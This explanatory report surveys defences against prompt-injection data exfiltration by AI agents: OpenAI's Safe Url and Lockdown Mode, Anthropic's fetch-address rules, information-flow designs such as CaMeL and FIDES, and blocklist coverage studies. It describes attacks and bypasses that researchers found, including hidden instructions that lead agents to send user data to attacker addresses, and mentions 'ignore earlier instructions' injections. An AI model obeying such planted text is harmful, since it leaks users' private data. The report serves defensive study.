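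OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. The most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and filters that look for hostile text usually miss well-developed attacks. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

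OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much the worker can give away. Safe Url similarly limits what a deceived agent can send. When it detects that information from a conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

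Showing users the actual data is better than asking them about an unfamiliar domain, because people can recognise their own address more easily than judge a stranger's website. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. It makes sense to include searches because a search query also sends data out.

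### Rehberger's assessment

Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI added its first address check that December, but it was unclear how the check decided an address was safe. Rehberger later found ways around it, and he also found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025, which stopped the attacks he had demonstrated.

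He calls the newer design "a significant improvement" but does not consider the problem solved. An agent that can load only public addresses still chooses which ones to load, and anyone who can observe those visits may learn a little from its choices. OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this remaining leak, according to Rehberger. How much it matters depends on the secret. The leak is slow, which makes it a poor way to steal a long contract, but a single yes-or-no answer could reveal whether a company plans a merger.

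Rehberger proposes two limits on repeat visits. The software could keep a copy of each response for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same page never reaches the site. It could also refuse to load the same full address twice in one session. He expects small leaks would still be possible, but harder to carry out.

He also worries that a company may have a good check and still release a product whose developers did not know to use it, as happened with the mobile and desktop apps. An egress proxy does not depend on each developer knowing about the check.

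### Anthropic's rule against self-built addresses

Anthropic's fetching tool for developers achieves something similar without a web index. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, in a user's message, the output of the developer's own tools, or earlier search or fetch results. If hidden instructions tell Claude to attach private data to an attacker's address, the tool rejects the combined address because it is new. Willison tested the consumer Claude app in September 2025 and found that the restriction worked there too.

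OpenAI and Anthropic rely on different evidence that an address is safe. OpenAI uses an index that comes from outside the conversation. The index may include an attacker's public pages, but their addresses cannot contain user data the attacker does not yet have. Anthropic accepts addresses from the conversation, which makes new and unlisted pages easier to use, but strangers may have written some of that conversation. Willison noted in 2025 that many applications paste untrusted text into what the tool treats as the user's message. He still thought the ban on addresses the agent builds itself protected against the common attacks.

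In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile website could extract a user's name, home city and employer by exploiting the tool's permission to follow links in pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, removed that permission.

Every address in such an attack satisfies the rule that Claude must not build its own addresses. The rule was weak because the attacker could supply the addresses Claude was allowed to choose from. The correction removes those choices, but it also makes browsing less useful, because research normally involves following links from page to page.

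Products built on Claude's API may not have the correction. A newer, Chinese-language edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, still lists addresses from earlier fetch results as acceptable by default. Developers can use the `url_sources` setting to reject those addresses while accepting ones from search results.

The same setting lets a developer exclude tools that can repeat text Claude wrote. By default, results from a developer's own tools count as a valid source, so an address Claude wrote could become acceptable just because a tool printed it. Anthropic's example is a tool that runs Claude's code and returns whatever the code prints.

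According to the newer documentation, the tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. It rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or access key too, unless the credential appears in the text of a user's message or in the developer's instructions to the model. These limits reduce what one request can leak, but they would not block an address containing a short medical diagnosis. Developers can cap the number of fetches, but there is no cap by default.

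Anthropic warns that some risk remains even with the ban on addresses the agent builds itself. It suggests that developers worried about exfiltration turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches, or restrict it to known safe domains. An allowlist is still useful alongside an address rule because it keeps the agent off an attacker's site, where the attacker could see which pages it visits.

### Removing the way out

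Willison wants to go further and remove one part of the lethal trifecta altogether, usually the agent's way of sending data out.

The alternatives are less promising. When researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor act against its user, Cursor's maker advised connecting it only to trusted content. Willison considers that difficult because hostile text can reach a model in so many ways. Operators can reduce access to private data more easily, and he recommends giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. This makes theft less damaging but does not prevent it.

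Removing a channel does not always remove much functionality. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported that an agent in Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, could leak data through its web search tool because the tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. Willison suggested removing support for addresses as a short-term fix. Users could still have searched the web, but Notion would have had to consider its connections to other services separately.

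OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is much more restrictive, letting ChatGPT browse only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address the compromised agent writes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as an optional setting for people who face unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it on personal accounts in June.

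OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, sets out what users give up:

- Search results may be out of date or missing.
- ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary answers.
- Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though it can use files that the user uploads.
- Code from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and programming, cannot use the network.

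Removing the channel takes away most of the product's value for someone who wants an agent to compare current prices or book a trip, but a lawyer who uploads a confidential contract and asks for a summary may hardly notice.

Lockdown Mode does not block every way data can leak. It does not affect network access in Codex or automatically turn off connected apps in workspaces that an employer manages. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an app's write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker cannot see the result. A user on a personal account can also switch the mode off for one chat. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer, since the mode acts only on the last stage of the attack.

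Willison likes the design because fixed rules enforce it, with no AI model for an attacker to fool. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users do not need the stricter mode.

The best case against removing capabilities is that models and their AI reviewers may become good enough at resisting attacks. In tests Anthropic published in August 2026, an outside firm tried 72 prompt injection scenarios against Claude Code with its AI reviewer switched on. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of the company's current models. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted the reviewer could stop an agent from installing a seemingly legitimate package that steals data once it runs.

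The result is strong evidence that these attacks have become much harder, but it does not show what will happen when an attacker has months to develop a new one. An operator with public code and a disposable test machine might reasonably accept that uncertainty. A hospital has better reason to remove the outbound channel.

### Tracking where data came from

Removing a capability affects harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. Information-flow control is more selective because it lets an agent use both private files and the web while preventing hidden instructions from making the agent send the files' contents to an outsider.

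The idea comes from conventional computer security, where Dorothy Denning set out a formal model in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how it applies to agents. Software labels each piece of data. A confidentiality label might be L for public or H for secret, with the ordering L ⊑ H, which means public data may go wherever secret data may go, but not the reverse. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

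When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of a public web page and a secret file is secret. The software checks these labels before it runs a tool that sends data out. The paper's policy permits the call if the recipient is allowed to receive the data, or if no untrusted content influenced the agent's decision to make the call. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a private document to an accountant, but an instruction hidden in a web page cannot cause the same transfer.

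Software cannot easily tell which sentence in the context window influenced an answer, so a cautious system has to apply the strictest labels to everything the model writes. After reading one untrusted email and one private file, an agent might be unable to look up the weather because the request could contain something from the file. Researchers call this over-tainting. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs that reduce it by replacing data with variables that software can track.

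Google DeepMind's CaMeL design and Microsoft's FIDES both keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. TechSpot explains that CaMeL's planning model can call tools but sees only a placeholder for an email's contents, while a second model reads the email but has no tools or memory. The planning model writes its steps in a restricted form of Python, and the software that runs them records where each value came from.

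Suppose a user asks the agent to find a meeting date in a supplier's email and send it to a colleague. The planning model writes three steps: fetch the email, ask the reading model for the date, and send it to the colleague. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the reading model may follow it and return nonsense instead of a date. But the reading model cannot add a forwarding step or change the recipient, because the plan already exists and the recipient came from the user. If a later step would send a sensitive value somewhere unsuitable, the software can block that step or ask the user.

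FIDES labels individual variables and can hide a tool's output from the planner or reveal it when needed. If the planner only has to pass a document to another tool, it can pass the variable without reading the document, so its context stays trusted. Its context doesn't stay trusted if it has to read the document to decide what to do next.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" before CaMeL and thought it finally changed that. CaMeL is attractive because its protection does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

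Later researchers have tried to track data more closely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, covers NeuroTaint, which tracks influence through language models as well as ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive parts of a tool call. Some systems ask a language model to review a record of the agent's actions. This may catch indirect influence, but it is less certain than a fixed rule.

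*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) focuses on who is entitled to each piece of information. Before the agent starts, the user or the software registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Code then intercepts every outbound tool call, identifies the destination and works out which records could have influenced the message. A checker compares the message with those records, so it can look for paraphrases or coded references that a filter reading only the outgoing text might miss. The paper demonstrates the design blocking a leak, but the protection depends on complete registration because the checker can't compare a message with a secret that nobody recorded.

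Checking the exact address against a list of people entitled to the record could distinguish a colleague's Telegram or Slack account from an attacker's, because only the colleague is on the list.

The drawback is that many useful tasks do not fit a plan written in advance. A user may ask an agent to read a bug report and do whatever the report requires, so untrusted text has to influence the next action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues accept this limit. In a paper that Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for better security.

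Somebody also has to decide when a label is too strict. A company may want to publish a total calculated from confidential sales figures, even though automatic tracking marks the total as secret. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists relaxing labels safely as an open problem. Asking the user each time would bring back the approval prompts that people tend to accept.

Labels that exist only in the agent's own software also do not follow a private file into a separate program the agent starts. The operating system would need to track the data too, or a network sandbox would need to block the program's connections.

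## How much do blocklists catch, and how late?

If a blocklist stopped most leaks by itself, few operators would need allowlists, address checks or data labels, which all make an agent less useful or harder to set up. Several research groups have measured how many malicious sites blocklists contain and how long new ones take to be added. They studied phishing sites, scams and botnets (networks of infected devices), not servers that collect data from compromised agents, so their results only indirectly show how well a blocklist would stop a leak.

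### Phishing sites that last a few hours

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. A crawler visited each site every 30 minutes and treated it as down after three failed visits in a row. The researchers also downloaded the entries in Google Safe Browsing, the service behind Gemini's link check, and searched them for the same addresses.

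Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the sites. The median delay was 5.8 hours, but some very late listings raised the average to 4.5 days. Most of the sites were short-lived, and half were down within 5.46 hours of APWG detecting them.

The paper reports that 83.93% of the sites were already down before Safe Browsing detected them. This appears to be the share of sites that went down within 108.73 hours, Safe Browsing's average detection delay. It is not a count of sites that Safe Browsing listed too late, and it could not be one for the whole sample, because Safe Browsing never listed 81.6% of the sites. Elsewhere the paper describes the same figure as the share of listings that came after a site went down, which would be a different measurement.

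The median delay gives a less dramatic result. Slightly more than half of the sites were down after 5.8 hours, so a typical listing arrived at about the time a typical site disappeared. The medians are also safer to use because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It gives average lifetimes of 55.9 hours for listed sites, 36.0 hours for unlisted sites and 54.0 hours for all sites, but four-fifths of the sites were unlisted, so the overall average should be closer to 36.0.

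The sites that Safe Browsing listed stayed up for a median of 7.86 hours, compared with 2.67 hours for the rest. A site that stays up longer gives Google more time to find it, and Lee and colleagues also suggest that Google concentrates on high-impact sites. The 18.4% may therefore understate how well Safe Browsing protects people, since a site that lasts for days can reach more victims than one that lasts two hours. This is less reassuring for agents, because an attacker who emails hidden instructions to an agent that reads new mail immediately may need a server for only a few minutes.

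Redirects made detection harder. Safe Browsing took an average of 131 hours to list phishing addresses that redirected visitors, compared with 68 hours for the others. Lee and colleagues also found 1,994 groups of addresses that relied heavily on redirects. Safe Browsing detected 189 of these groups and listed the final destination for only 29 of them. A filter that blocks only the first address in a chain of redirects protects an agent that starts there, but not one whose instructions give the destination directly.

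Seven other lists matched fewer of the addresses, from none for PhishTank to about 5.8% for OpenPhish. PhishTank is well known, so its zero suggests that the method of comparison affected the results. The match rates may understate what the same data would catch in a DNS filter, because the study counted phishing addresses, and a list that blocks a whole domain can stop an address it has never recorded.

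### New scam sites and the advantage of a fake login page

In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) measured blocklist coverage from the moment they discovered each site. Their system uses AI models to investigate a website by following links, filling in forms with false details and checking claims elsewhere on the web. Between 1 and 28 October 2026, it took new domains from a public log of encryption certificates. Of these 21.7 million domains, 552,809 had working websites. The system flagged 4,054 of the websites as scams, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 by hand.

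As soon as the system detected a site, the researchers began opening it automatically with four protection tools, and they continued until a warning appeared or seven days had passed. Safe Browsing, in Chrome, flagged 16.3% of the sites at discovery and 33.0% after seven days. SmartScreen, the equivalent in Microsoft Edge, rose from 15.2% to 31.3%. The other two tools were browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton. Together, the four tools flagged 27.5% of the sites at discovery.

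These figures may overstate how well Safe Browsing's list performs. The researchers had turned on Chrome's Enhanced protection, which also checks pages in real time for threats Google has not seen before. A DNS filter around an agent can check only the domain name.

Coverage depended heavily on the kind of scam. Safe Browsing flagged 44.1% of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9% of the 3,108 others, which included fake shops, job offers and investment schemes. At least one of the four tools flagged 61.2% of the login-stealing sites and 17.4% of the rest. Safe Browsing's median delay also varied, from about 30 hours for sites that impersonated banks to 142 hours for home improvement scams. Over the week, its coverage rose from 44.1% to 69.8% for the bank sites and from 4.8% to 12.0% for the home improvement scams.

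A fake bank page has to resemble the real one, which gives a detector something to recognise. A server that collects data from an agent doesn't have to show anyone a page, so the 7.9% is probably a better guide to agent leaks than the 44.1%. Even the 7.9% may be too high, because a fake shop has visible content and victims who complain.

The study's own reports contributed to the increase over seven days, but it is unclear by how much. Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four services and to the hosting companies as soon as they identified it. Google confirmed that the reports contributed to 83 detections, about 12% of the roughly 675 sites that Safe Browsing added during the week. The reports may also have contributed to other detections without acknowledgement. Few new malicious sites receive a detailed report on their first day, so coverage after seven days was probably higher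 than it would have been without these reports.

### What happens to 1,000 new sites

Suppose 1,000 malicious sites go online in the same mix as the ReDence sample, with 231 trying to steal logins and 769 running other scams. On the day of discovery, Safe Browsing would flag about 102 of the login-stealing sites (44.1% of 231) and 61 of the others (7.9% of 769), or 163 in all. The table shows the results for each tool, based on its measured rates.

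| Tool | Flagged on day 0 | Flagged by day 7 | Not flagged by day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 163 | 330 | 670 |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 152 | 313 | 687 |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 160 | 384 | 616 |
| Norton Safe Web | 201 | 461 | 539 |
| At least one of the four | 275 | 461 or more | 539 or fewer |

Kaur and colleagues give no combined figure for day 7, but it is at least Norton's 461. Google credited the detection of some of Safe Browsing's 330 sites to the researchers. If none of those sites would otherwise have been listed, Safe Browsing's count would fall to about 309.

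Some of the unflagged sites would no longer be a danger, because a host had removed them or they had stopped working for some other reason. About 177 of the 1,000 sites would be unavailable on day 0 and 413 by day 7. Even if Safe Browsing had flagged none of those 413, at least 257 sites would still be reachable and unflagged after a week.

Detection depends more on the type of site than on the choice of tool. Safe Browsing would flag 441 of the 1,000 sites on day 0 if all of them stole logins, and 79 if none did.

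Which column applies to an agent depends on when the attacker uses the server. The day 0 figures apply if the attacker uses it the day it is set up, and the later figures apply if the attacker keeps it for a long campaign. Phishing victims also tend to arrive early. Lim, Mok and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 75% of them may reach a phishing site before blocklists include it.

### Lists that rarely agree

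Combining lists can fill some of the gaps. In the example, all four tools together flag 275 sites on day 0, 74 more than Norton alone. An extra list adds only the threats that the others lack.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sources of phishing data. APWG's was by far the largest, with 697,237 domains collected over 39 months. The other six, collected for only the last five months, added 68,673 domains that APWG's did not contain. Even a very large list therefore misses many sites that others have already found.

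The study also measured how long the other lists took to add domains that APWG had already detected:

| List | Median delay after APWG | Average delay after APWG |
|---|---|---|
| PhishStats | 2.3 days | 141.9 days |
| Malware-filter | 3.7 days | 255.6 days |
| OpenPhish | 4.1 days | 257.9 days |
| PhishTank | 4.4 days | 167.7 days |
| Phishing.Database | 64.4 days | 388.5 days |
| phishunt.io | 930.8 days | 676.1 days |

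The longest delays may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. They began recording APWG's domains in July 2021 but did not start on the other lists until the end of May 2024. If they dated each entry from when they first saw it, a domain that APWG and another list both added in 2022 would look like a very late addition to the other list. The medians of two to four days are more plausible as ordinary delays, but they cover only domains that eventually appeared on both lists. They leave out the second list's worst failures, which are the domains it never added.

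Lim and colleagues also measured the time between a domain's registration and its detection by APWG. The median was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had apparently registered for phishing, and 86 days for those that seemed to belong to hacked legitimate sites. An attacker may leave a new domain unused for a while, and a hacked site may be years old, so these figures do not show how long victims were at risk.

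Plonka and colleagues compared three free threat lists with a week of DNS traffic, 890 million responses in all, and found even less overlap among the lists. Of the 3,140 names that matched any list, 3,110 matched only one, 30 matched two, and none matched all three. A list of phishing and scam domains matched the fewest names, 27.

The overlap may be so small because each list contains real threats that the others miss, in which case an operator should combine them. Or many entries may be doubtful or out of date, in which case combining the lists mainly adds mistakes. The researchers did not check whether the matching names were malicious, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right. Plonka and colleagues point out that the curators also mean different things by "threat". An operator who installs one free list therefore relies on one curator's definition as well as that curator's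 ability to find examples.

### Malware and command servers

A botnet's command server, which sends instructions to infected devices, resembles a collection server more than a phishing page does, because it only needs to communicate with software. In *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched for command servers by imitating the first messages infected devices send and checking the replies. They found 382 live servers and looked them up in three threat feeds.

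VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies, missed 82 of the servers. URLhaus, a public list, missed 115, and IBM's X-Force missed 302. All three missed 64, so 83% of the servers appeared in at least one feed. This is much better than the 27.5% that four tools achieved against new scam sites.

The search was biased in the feeds' favour, however, because the researchers saved time by looking only in small blocks of network addresses around 288 servers already in historical records. Of the 382 live servers they found, 188 were among those 288. If the feeds contained all 188, the 64 unreported servers made up a third of the other 194. A server far from any known botnet would probably be even harder to find.

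These servers were also hard to confirm. When Alam and colleagues probed a selection of networks every two days for 20 days, a typical server answered only about one probe in ten. A crawler that probed only once would usually have missed it. The results concern numerical IP addresses, so they apply more directly to firewalls than to protective DNS.

Blocklists did much worse on threats found on social media. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects suspicious domains and web addresses from posts in several languages. Over 31 days, PhishTank lacked 95.4% of the 4,914 items checked against it, and URLhaus lacked all but three of 787 (99.6%). Some of the missing items may not have been malicious, since people can post mistaken warnings.

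Public feeds missed most of the threats that people discussed on social media, but when a feed did list a threat, it was often first to do so. *TIBlender* had the item first in only 31.3% of its 227 matches with PhishTank.

Blocklists do better against devices that keep contacting the same servers. Quad9 reports that its DNS service refused nearly a billion lookups from Venezuela and Colombia alone in the first half of 2026 because of a botnet of Android television boxes. Many of the boxes were infected before anyone bought them.

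### Why some tests report 95%

Independent laboratory tests show far more favourable results. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) tested products against 250 phishing addresses and 250 harmless ones. Avast's free antivirus blocked 95% of the phishing addresses and Dr. Web's product blocked 38%, with no false alarms from either. In a May 2026 test, NordVPN's antivirus blocked 96% of 275 live phishing addresses, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN’s next-gen antivirus aces independent testing with a 96% phishing block rate* (2026).

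NordVPN blocked 94% of phishing sites in the laboratory's test for the third quarter of 2026 and came third behind Avast and Norton (TechRadar's *NordVPN's antivirus tool blocks 94% of phishing sites in latest independent test* (2026)), so Norton's antivirus must have blocked at least 94%. In October, Norton's browser extension, Safe Web, flagged only 20.1% of the ReDence sites at discovery, and 49.9% of those that stole logins. The antivirus and the extension are different products, but the gap is so large that the choice of sites probably explains more of it than the difference in products does.

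Researchers can test only addresses that they already know to be phishing, and the pages that one detector recognises are often easy for others to recognise too. The way researchers find their examples therefore affects the coverage they measure, which is called sampling bias. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious sites, of which 300 are fake login pages and 700 are servers that show visitors nothing. A blocklist contains 270 of the pages and 14 of the servers. A test that uses only login pages would measure its coverage as 90%, but it would cover 28.4% of all the sites.

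URLhaus contained 70% of the servers in the BotScan sample but 0.4% of the items that TIBlender compared with it. Neither percentage measures the list's coverage of malicious sites in general.

The bias is greatest when the test sites come from the list itself, because the list then scores 100% however many threats it misses. Quad9's *DNS Blocking Effectiveness* describes a milder case. Quad9 blocked more than 97% of the malicious hosts in an independent test, but one of its data suppliers had apparently imported the same threat list that the tester used. Quad9 acknowledges that this produced the high score and does not expect any service to do so well every time. It also argues, rightly, that combining many suppliers is a legitimate way to improve protection. But the test mainly showed that Quad9 had obtained a particular list, and could not show how well it blocks threats missing from that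 list.

*PhishLumos* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for blocklists. The system starts with one phishing address and looks for others in the same campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were not in the researchers' original data, and at least one of about 90 security engines on VirusTotal later flagged 80.5% of them. Security companies evidently find most of the sites in a large campaign eventually. An operator would struggle to match that figure, because a filter that blocked every address flagged by any of the 90 engines would also produce the false alarms of all 90. The result is also weak evidence about servers with no links to a known campaign.

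The ReDence sample is also biased because it includes only scams that the AI system recognised. The researchers checked 2,000 sites that the system had judged harmless and found one scam. At that rate, the system would have missed roughly 270 scams among 548,755 sites, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the test sites themselves. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) launched 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites over nine months and reported them to blocklist operators. They knew when each site had started and didn't need anyone else to discover it. They also found a type of evasive page that the blocklists could not detect. The coverage they measured is now out of date, but the method would work well for studying leaks by agents. Researchers could set up harmless servers that only receive test data,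 leave some of them unreported, and see whether any list ever adds them.

### Old entries and false alarms

A blocklist also gets worse as its entries age. Half of the phishing sites in *7 Days Later* were down within 5.46 hours, but an entry can remain on a list for months. DNSFilter's *DNS Filtering Comparisons* suggests that old entries helped Quad9 in the independent test. DNSFilter believes that Quad9 had probably imported many public feeds without expiry dates, and that most of the high-scoring services were blocking domains that were no longer threats. DNSFilter competes with Quad9 and did not prove this, but a test based on old threats does favor services that never delete entries.

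An old blocklist entry is harmless while nobody uses the domain. It becomes a false positive, meaning a block on a legitimate site, when a new owner registers the domain or a business cleans up a hacked website. For example, if a shop removes a phishing page from its server but the domain stays on the list, an agent still can't read the shop's opening hours. Such false positives could be common. Lim and colleagues classified about a third of the phishing domains in their data as hacked legitimate ones. That estimate is rough, because they put a domain in this group whenever it matched none of their four signs of malicious registration.

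Deleting entries quickly can expose people to sites that come back online. In *7 Days Later*, 9,164 sites, or 3.2% of the total, came back after failing three visits in a row. A list that removed every site after 90 minutes offline would have stopped blocking these. The sites that stayed online beyond Safe Browsing's average delay of 4.5 days lasted another 7.2 days on average. Any fixed expiry date will be too early for some sites and too late for others, so a list needs to keep checking its entries.

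Laboratory tests are only limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Avast and Dr. Web blocked none of the 250 harmless addresses in the November 2025 test, but a product that wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless sites would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. At that rate, an agent that visited 1,000 harmless sites would hit about 12 mistaken blocks. The true rate may be much lower, since so few names in the traffic that Plonka and colleagues studied matched any list.

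The measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sites are tested. *PhishLumos* reports no false positives in a check of its rules against top-ranking websites, but the owners and users of those sites would complain soonest about a mistake. A small museum or a local clinic, the kind of obscure site that research agents often need, could stay wrongly listed for much longer before anyone noticed.

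## Would a blocklist ever learn of the address an attacker uses?

Studies of blocklist coverage can only count malicious sites that somebody has found. Most blocklists rely on victims' reports and web crawls, which may never turn up a server that collects leaked data, because it needs no visible page and no visitors. If so, blocklists cover these servers even less well than they cover new scam sites.

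That conclusion is an inference from how blocklists work. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the addresses that compromised agents sent data to were on any blocklist at the time. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it favours blocklists.

### How an address comes to notice

Phishing is unusually easy to prove, and *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals choose where to buy domains, focused on it partly because a screenshot of a fake page is clear evidence. Spamhaus and SURBL, two large blocklist providers, find some malicious domains by examining the links in spam, according to *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026). A server that collects leaked data may have no fake page to screenshot and may never be linked in spam.

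The attacker has to put the address in the instructions, because the compromised agent needs to know where to send the data. Anyone who can read the instructions can therefore learn the address. Researchers can download and inspect a public software package, and a crawler can find instructions on a public web page. Spam analysis might find the address in an email sent to thousands of people, but an email to one employee is much harder for outsiders to discover, and a blocklist provider may never see it.

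Botnet command servers are the closest comparison that researchers have measured, and threat feeds listed most of those in the BotScan study. However, command servers are easier to discover because every copy of the malware contains the server's address and infected devices contact it repeatedly. Neither may be true of a server that collects data from one agent. BotScan's counts also don't show how long each server had been running before a feed listed it, so an operator can't use them to judge whether a feed would help on a server's first day.

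Searching for domains that one person bought together can identify a domain nobody has visited. Rose and Aaron used this method to look for domains the blocklists had missed. They started with blocklisted domains and searched for others bought from the same seller within minutes, placed on the same hosting and named in the same pattern. In case studies of small domain endings such as .pink and .gift, this raised the number of suspected malicious domains by 38% to 63%. One group contained 442 names for fake Telegram pages, and the blocklists had only 77 of them.

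The method could find a collection server if its owner bought the server's domain as part of a batch. But an attacker who needs one address to steal data from one company can buy a single domain, which leaves no batch to trace.

Blocklists can also miss domains that the authorities have published. In May 2025 the FBI released more than 332,000 domains linked to Funnull, a company that supplied the infrastructure for investment scams. Rose and Aaron found only 56.6% of them on the blocklists they monitored, counting listings from before and after the release. List operators may have left out some domains because they were inactive, but the gap is large given that anyone could download the names from the FBI.

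### Hidden instructions on public web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. Google first used software to search for common phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether each passage belonged on its page, and people reviewed the results. The first stage mostly found harmless text, including articles about prompt injection.

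Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. Google found only a small number that tried to steal data, and these were crude. The example it published came from a site owner running an experiment. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a low starting point, so there were still few cases. Google expects both their number and their sophistication to grow. The archive omits most social media and pages behind a login, and the search could miss instructions that used unfamiliar wording. The study did not cover private emails or documents, so it provides little evidence about attacks on a particular company.

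A crawl of this kind could help blocklists, because software that finds hidden instructions on a web page could also extract the destination address and add it to a list before any agent follows the instructions. This would work even if the destination server showed nothing to visitors. Google does not describe using the results this way or report whether any list already included the destinations.

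### How quickly attackers can replace a domain

Once a domain is on a blocklist, its owner can buy another. Nosyk and colleagues examined 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing between 2023 and early 2024 through 31 registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Nearly half of the domains were on sale for $2 or less.

The researchers then compared the number of malicious domains with the terms that each registrar offered for each domain ending. Their statistical model estimated how the number changed with one feature while the others stayed the same:

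| Feature of the offer | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Each $1 of discount | 49% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Software access for creating accounts or registering domains | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Checks of the buyer's email or phone before purchase | 70% fewer |

Software access was therefore associated with about five times as many malicious domains. This correlation fits the idea that attackers value cheap domains they can replace automatically, but it doesn't prove that a registrar would lose four-fifths of its criminal customers by withdrawing the access.

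Fast suspension did little to deter attackers. The time a registrar took to suspend malicious domains had almost no relation to how many it attracted, perhaps because a phishing site can collect enough passwords in a short time. An attacker who needs only one request from one agent has even less reason to avoid registrars that suspend domains quickly.

Nosyk and colleagues also measured how long domains stayed up after being blocklisted. The 768 domains they reported to registrars lasted an average of 70 minutes, and the others an average of 61 minutes. Lim and colleagues give a much longer average of 11.5 days between a phishing domain's detection and its removal. One likely reason for the difference is that Nosyk and colleagues excluded every domain still active a month after its listing. Both studies measure from the time a blocklist detects the domain, so neither covers the earlier period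 in which a new collection server would receive leaked data.

### Bulk buyers and single purchases

Rose and Aaron report that buyers registered about 85 million domains under generic endings, such as .com and .top, in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, had appeared on at least one of the blocklists that Interisle monitors.

The true number of malicious domains is probably higher. Rose and Aaron expect the lists to reach about 10.1 million of the 2025 domains by the end of 2026. Research by ICANN suggests that for every three listed domains, the same buyers register another two that the lists miss. At that ratio, there would be 16.8 million malicious domains, or 20% of all the new domains. If the estimate is right, the combined lists had found about half of the malicious domains by May and will eventually find 60%, while a single list would find fewer.

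About 88% of the blocklisted domains came from bulk purchases. Interisle counts a purchase as bulk when at least ten blocklisted domains come from the same registrar with no more than ten minutes between consecutive registrations. The other 12% include smaller batches and single purchases. It is unclear whether criminals rarely buy domains one at a time or whether blocklists rarely include the ones bought that way. The second possibility matters more for agents, because an attacker may need only one domain for a targeted theft.

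Bulk buying is less common when phishing domains are counted alone. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) found that 37% of phishing domains were bought in bulk, up from 27% a year earlier. The number of phishing domains then doubled, from 1.54 million in the year to April 2025 to 3.10 million in the following year, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which publishes Interisle's data.

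Some attackers use free website services instead of buying a domain. These services give each customer an address under a domain that the service owns. Phishers used such addresses in 432,990 attacks in the year to April 2026, about 10% of the 4.25 million that the Cybercrime Information Center counted. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) points out that many companies trust every address under these shared domains. An attacker can also replace an address without registering a domain, and checking the shared domain's age won't reveal that the address is new, because the domain has existed for years.

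### Refusing every new domain

The main response to this problem is to block all new domains, even without evidence that they are malicious. A filter looks up a domain's registration date, or the date a DNS operator first saw a request for it, and refuses connections until the domain reaches a minimum age. A less strict filter allows the connection but raises an alert, or holds it until a person approves it.

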